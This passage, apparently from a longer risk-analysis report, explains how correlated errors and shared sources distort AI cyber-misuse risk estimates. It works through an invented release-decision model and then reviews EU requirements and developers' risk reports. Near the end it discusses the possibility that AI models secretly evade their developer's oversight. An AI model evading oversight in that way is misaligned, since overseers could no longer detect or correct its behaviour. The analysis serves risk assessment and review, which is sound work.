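They then divide each value by the sum of the absolute values to get percentages. In an invented example, AI doubles the number of actors, leaves attempts unchanged, multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 and multiplies damage by 1.1. The shares are 58%, 0%, 34% and 8%.

In SaferAI's results, the number of attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any scenario. Among the attack steps, execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation had the most influence. In the small-firm ransomware model, experts estimated only these five steps, so the others couldn't contribute anything, and the ranking partly reflects which steps SaferAI chose to estimate.

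This method also leaves out the effect of correlation, because it uses the mean of each factor separately. In the panel with one enthusiastic expert, the separate means give an uplift of 2.2 instead of 9.9. The remaining factor of 4.4 comes from the four estimates being high together. The Shapley values don't assign it to anything, so a modeller should report it separately.

Shapley effects have a similar name to Shapley values, but they divide the variance of the result, rather than the uplift, among the inputs. They work even when the inputs are correlated. A factor that AI is certain to double has a large share of the uplift but no share of the variance. A factor whose value is very uncertain but whose mean AI doesn't change has a large share of the variance but no share of the uplift.

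Simpler ways of dividing variance fail when factors are correlated. For the three lognormal factors, suppose each pair has a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale. Each factor alone then explains 67% of the variance in the logarithm of harm, so the shares add up to 200%. Each factor's Shapley effect is a third of the variance. But a factor can have a Shapley effect just because it is correlated with another factor that affects harm. If harm depends on a single factor, and a second one has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the second factor's Shapley effect is 32% of the variance.

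The most common sensitivity check moves one factor from its median to its 95th percentile while holding the rest fixed. For one of the three lognormal factors, this multiplies harm by 5.2. At a correlation of 0.5, though, a high value for one factor makes high values for the others more likely, and typical harm would be 27 times as high. At a correlation of 1, it would be 139 times as high. Holding the other factors fixed is appropriate for studying a policy that changes only one of them, such as arresting some of the groups, but it gives the wrong answer about a mistake in a source used to estimate several factors.

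### Attributing uncertainty to sources

The modeller can avoid much of this difficulty by identifying the sources of the uncertainty. An invented version of the ransomware model multiplies eight factors, five estimated from BountyBench and three from Cybench. On the log scale, each factor has three kinds of error: one from its benchmark (standard deviation 0.2), one from the experts' general view of AI (0.15), and one specific to that factor (0.3).

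A shared error affects several factors in the same direction, so the modeller multiplies its standard deviation by the number of factors and then squares it. For separate errors, the modeller adds up the variances:

| Source of error | Variance in the log of harm | Share of the total | Share within one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | (5 × 0.2)² = 1.00 | 28% | 26% (five factors) |
| Cybench | (3 × 0.2)² = 0.36 | 10% | 26% (three factors) |
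| Experts' general view of AI | (8 × 0.15)² = 1.44 | 41% | 15% |
| Separate errors | 8 × 0.3² = 0.72 | 20% | 59% |

The experts' general view contributes the most error to the total, even though it contributes the least to any one factor. Someone who examined the factors one at a time would therefore spend money on reducing the separate errors, which account for only a fifth of the variance in the total.

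In a simulation, the modeller can label each draw with the expert it came from and average the logarithm of harm for each expert. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, is the share due to disagreement between experts. This share doesn't include mistakes that all the experts make. The same calculation works for a benchmark if its score has a distribution. In SaferAI's published results the scores are fixed, so the benchmarks' share would be zero, however unreliable they are. The share for a fixed assumption, such as the 30% payment rate, would also be zero. To see the effect of these inputs, the modeller has to give them a range first, or change them by hand and rerun the model.

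The sources can also be correlated, for example if the experts formed their view of AI partly from benchmark results. The modeller can then calculate Shapley effects for the sources instead of the factors. There are usually fewer sources than factors, and the modeller can improve a source by replacing an old test score or recruiting experts from another field.

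## A worked model, and what a reviewer should ask for

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI model that could help criminals carry out cyberattacks. It will release the model only if there is at most a 10% chance that attacks using it cause more than $100 million of damage a year. The numbers in this example are invented.

The company's modeller estimates all four factors in the risk equation from one benchmark score. The score may overstate what the AI can do for real criminals, state it fairly or understate it. Each possibility implies different values for the factors:

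| | Score overstates ability | Score is fair | Score understates ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Actors | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $0.2m | $0.25m | $0.4m |
| Yearly loss | $4m | $18m | $240m |

The last row assumes that all four factors follow the same case. If the score understates ability, for example, 300 actors make 6,000 attempts, 600 of them succeed, and the loss is $240 million. No factor is more than 2.5 times its value in the middle column, but the loss is 13 times as high.

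### Separate and shared errors

If all the factors follow the same case, the mean loss is

0.25 × $4m + 0.5 × $18m + 0.25 × $240m = $70m

The loss exceeds $100 million only if the score understates ability, so the chance of that is 25%.

A modeller who lets each factor vary separately gets a very different answer. The averages are 175 actors, 13.5 attempts, a 5% chance of success and $0.275 million of damage, and their product is about $32.5 million. The four factors can now combine in 81 ways, and only six of these give a loss above $100 million:

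| Actors | Attempts | Success | Damage | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 10% | $0.4m | $240m | 0.4% |
| 300 | 20 | 10% | $0.25m | $150m | 0.8% |
| 300 | 12 | 10% | $0.4m | $144m | 0.8% |
| 300 | 20 | 10% | $0.2m | $120m | 0.4% |
| 300 | 10 | 10% | $0.4m | $120m | 0.4% |
| 150 | 20 | 10% | $0.4m | $120m | 0.8% |

Before rounding, the probabilities add up to 3.5%. The model therefore passes the company's rule if the factors vary separately and fails it if they all follow the same case.

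The truth is probably somewhere in between. The damage per attack, for instance, depends on the victims' backups and insurance as well as on the AI. A simple way to represent this is to let all four factors follow the same case with probability w and vary separately the rest of the time. The chance of losing more than $100 million is then

0.25 × w + 0.035 × (1 − w)

| w | Mean loss | Chance of more than $100m | Verdict |
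|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32.5m | 3.5% | Pass |
| 0.2 | $40m | 7.8% | Pass |
| 0.4 | $47m | 12.1% | Fail |
| 0.7 | $59m | 18.6% | Fail |
| 1 | $70m | 25% | Fail |

The chance reaches 10% when w is about 0.30, which is the turning point. In this model, w is also the rank correlation between any two factors.

### Why the turning point is more useful than a best guess

Nobody has measured w, so the modeller has to guess it. A guess of 0.2 gives a 7.8% chance, and the company would release the AI. A guess of 0.4 gives 12.1%, and the company would hold the AI back. Someone who saw only one result wouldn't know that a small change in the guess could reverse the decision.

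A disagreement about w matters to the release decision only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of the turning point, 0.30. Two experts who put w at 0.5 and 0.9 would make the same decision. In this example, all four factors come from one score, so it would be hard to argue that w is below 0.30.

A decision-maker who is unsure about w can use its average, because the chance of a large loss rises linearly with w. Someone who thinks w is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7 would use 0.4, at which the model fails.

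The turning point depends on the other inputs, so the modeller should also report how it moves. Here the chance that the score understates ability varies, while the chance that it overstates ability stays at 25%:

| Chance that the score understates ability | More than $100m, separate | More than $100m, shared | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 10% | None, always passes |
| 15% | 0.8% | 15% | 0.65 |
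| 20% | 1.9% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 25% | 3.5% | 25% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 5.8% | 30% | 0.17 |
| 35% | 8.8% | 35% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 40% | None, always fails |

The company could therefore learn more from better testing than from arguing at length about correlation. If new tests cut the chance of understatement to 10%, the AI would pass at any value of w.

How the factors share their error matters less. If each factor has its own chance of following the shared case, instead of all four following it or none, the verdict changes when the correlation between any two factors is about 0.24.

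The company could also add a safeguard. If the safeguard stops 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded, the largest possible loss falls to $96 million, and the AI passes at any w. But a more capable AI might help criminals get around the safeguard. If the safeguard stops only 40% of otherwise successful attacks when the success rate without it would be 10%, the largest loss is $144 million and the turning point rises only to 0.39. The modeller should therefore include safeguards in the table of sources.

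### What a report should contain

Someone who reads the company's risk report should be able to repeat this reasoning without access to the model. That takes five items:

| Item | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Table of sources | One benchmark score for all four factors, and insurers' records for damage |
| Dependence assumed, with the reason | w between 0.4 and 0.8, because one score informs every factor but damage also depends on the victims |
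| Results for separate and shared errors | Mean of $32.5m and a 3.5% chance of exceeding the limit if separate, $70m and 25% if shared |
| Turning point | w of 0.30, or 0.17 if the chance of understatement is 30% |
| Common causes left out | Faults in the testing software, and a collapse in police work |

The modeller should write down the assumed dependence before calculating the turning point. Otherwise, a company that wants to release its AI could learn that the turning point is 0.30 and then find reasons to assume a dependence of 0.25.

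The two sets of results aren't always the lowest and highest possible. If attackers need only one of several routes, or if some errors offset each other, the modeller also needs bounds that hold for any dependence between the inputs.

The list of omitted causes can matter as much as the calculation. Suppose the factors do vary separately, but the modeller left out a fault that would push the loss above $100 million on its own. A 7% chance of that fault would turn the pass into a fail. The modeller may not be able to estimate that chance, but can at least name the fault and say whether it would raise or lower the risk.

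### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can start with these questions:

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Where did each number originally come from? | Entries such as "historical data" or "expert judgement" with no further detail |
| Which kind of dependence does the model include? | The modeller conditions each attack step on the previous one and considers the matter settled |
| Which factors change if the AI is better than its score suggests? | Only one changes, although several rely on the score |
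| How wide is the final range? | A long chain of uncertain factors gives a narrow range |
| How many independent tests support the score? | The modeller counts several benchmarks as separate confirmation, although one team ran them all with the same tools |
| How much does each source add to the uncertainty? | The benchmark adds nothing because its score is fixed |
| Does the mean depend on one expert? | The report has only the panel's average |
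| What dependence would change the decision? | The report has one best guess and no turning point |

The reviewer can check the width of the range with little more than the number of factors. Suppose a model multiplies eight lognormal factors, and each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of its median. If the errors are independent, the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 7 of its median. If the errors are fully shared, that factor rises to 256. A published 90% range that extends to only three times the median would be too narrow even for independent errors. The reviewer should then ask whether the modeller cut off the extremes or reported the uncertainty in the average loss instead of the loss itself.

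Treating several benchmarks as separate confirmation can also reverse a decision. Suppose three benchmarks put the company's AI at the same level of ability, and each has the original 25%, 50% and 25% chances of overstating it, being fair and understating it. If their errors are independent and the modeller had no earlier view of the AI's ability, the chance that all three understate it is

0.25³ / (0.25³ + 0.5³ + 0.25³) = 10%

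The AI would then pass at any w. But if the same poor testing tools affected all three benchmarks in the same way, the chance is still 25%, and the AI fails once w exceeds 0.30. The reviewer should ask what could have made all three scores wrong and whether anyone checked for it.

If the report gives a highest plausible value for every factor, the reviewer can multiply these values. If the product is below the limit, no assumption about dependence can push the loss above it, provided the values really are the highest plausible. Otherwise, the reviewer has good reason to ask for the turning point.

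### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter lists large-scale cyberattacks as one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

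The chapter doesn't cover dependence between estimates. Signatories don't have to identify shared inputs, justify an assumption of independence or show how their results change without it. The most closely related remark is that one risk can trigger others, which is about dependence between events.

When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for problems such as under-elicitation and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. The chapter doesn't set the size of the margin, and one that ignores shared errors could easily be too small. In the invented model, a company could double its 3.5% estimate as a precaution and still pass, even though the chance is seven times the original estimate if errors are fully shared.

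Signatories must decide whether each separate risk is acceptable and whether their overall risk is acceptable. The chapter has no method for combining the risks, and the chance of a very large total depends on whether the risk estimates share errors. The chapter also allows signatories to use ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers.

A reviewer at the AI Office, the EU body that receives the developers' reports, could still use several of the existing requirements to ask about dependence:

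- Developers must use risk modelling methods that are at least "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. Nuclear analysts have dealt with correlated estimates for decades, so a reviewer could argue that this includes them.
- Developers must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A turning point is such a condition.
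- Developers must report all relevant test results and how they elicited the AI's abilities. This provides much of what a table of sources needs.
- Developers who can't find a qualified outside evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The chapter also requires developers to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the AI and build it into other systems. This is narrower than a requirement to explain the uncertainty in every estimate.

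Outsiders will find it harder to ask these questions, because developers only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting recommend reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. A small addition at one of these reviews would be to require developers to report results for both separate and shared errors.

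### What developers disclose

Developers rarely express their limits on cyber risk as probabilities. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and found that most work as yes-or-no tests of ability, often with undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few contain numbers. Magic, an AI company, uses a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks as one of its thresholds. But this threshold covers only one factor, so it doesn't show what happens when several change together.

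The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers limits on risk itself hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to state the main assumptions behind their threat models and to consider recording which tests are relevant to which threats. Such a record would be a good start on a table of sources.

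Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, but has no category for misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic summarises each risk in words, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary has no probabilities and no account of how errors in the four ratings might be related, so a reader can't use it to calculate a turning point.

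Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, has a more formal model of misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, but its section on chemical and biological weapons is less formal. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic divides misalignment risk into several types and treats each as a product of three terms, most of which it rates in words such as "low" or "somewhat low".

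Many of the ratings for misalignment share one input, the claim that the AI models are unlikely to be able to secretly evade Anthropic's oversight. If this claim is wrong, a lack of evidence for misalignment means much less, and Anthropic is also less likely to catch harmful behaviour in time. In an invented example, a model multiplies three terms, each of which is 5% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, and there is a 10% chance that the claim is false. The product averages 1.3%, but multiplying the three separate averages gives 0.09%, which is about 15 times too low. A reviewer can't correct this error if the terms are given only as ratings such as "low".

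Anthropic has disclosed a real case in which finding one fault changed its view of how likely others were. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards on platforms where contractors give feedback on AI models. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it concluded that similar gaps were now more likely, and it changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

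That is the right way to reason about a common cause. The February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so discovering the missing filter also gave evidence about the company's methods. In a quantitative model, Anthropic would have raised the probability of failure for every safeguard it had checked in the same way.

Recent cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A modeller would want to know how many of the underlying terms the incidents changed.

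Outside reviewers could ask about this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the risk reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request external reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

A reviewer of a misuse model should look for the kind of omission that METR found in Anthropic's February report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaints about how Anthropic presented the available evidence in that section, but objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.
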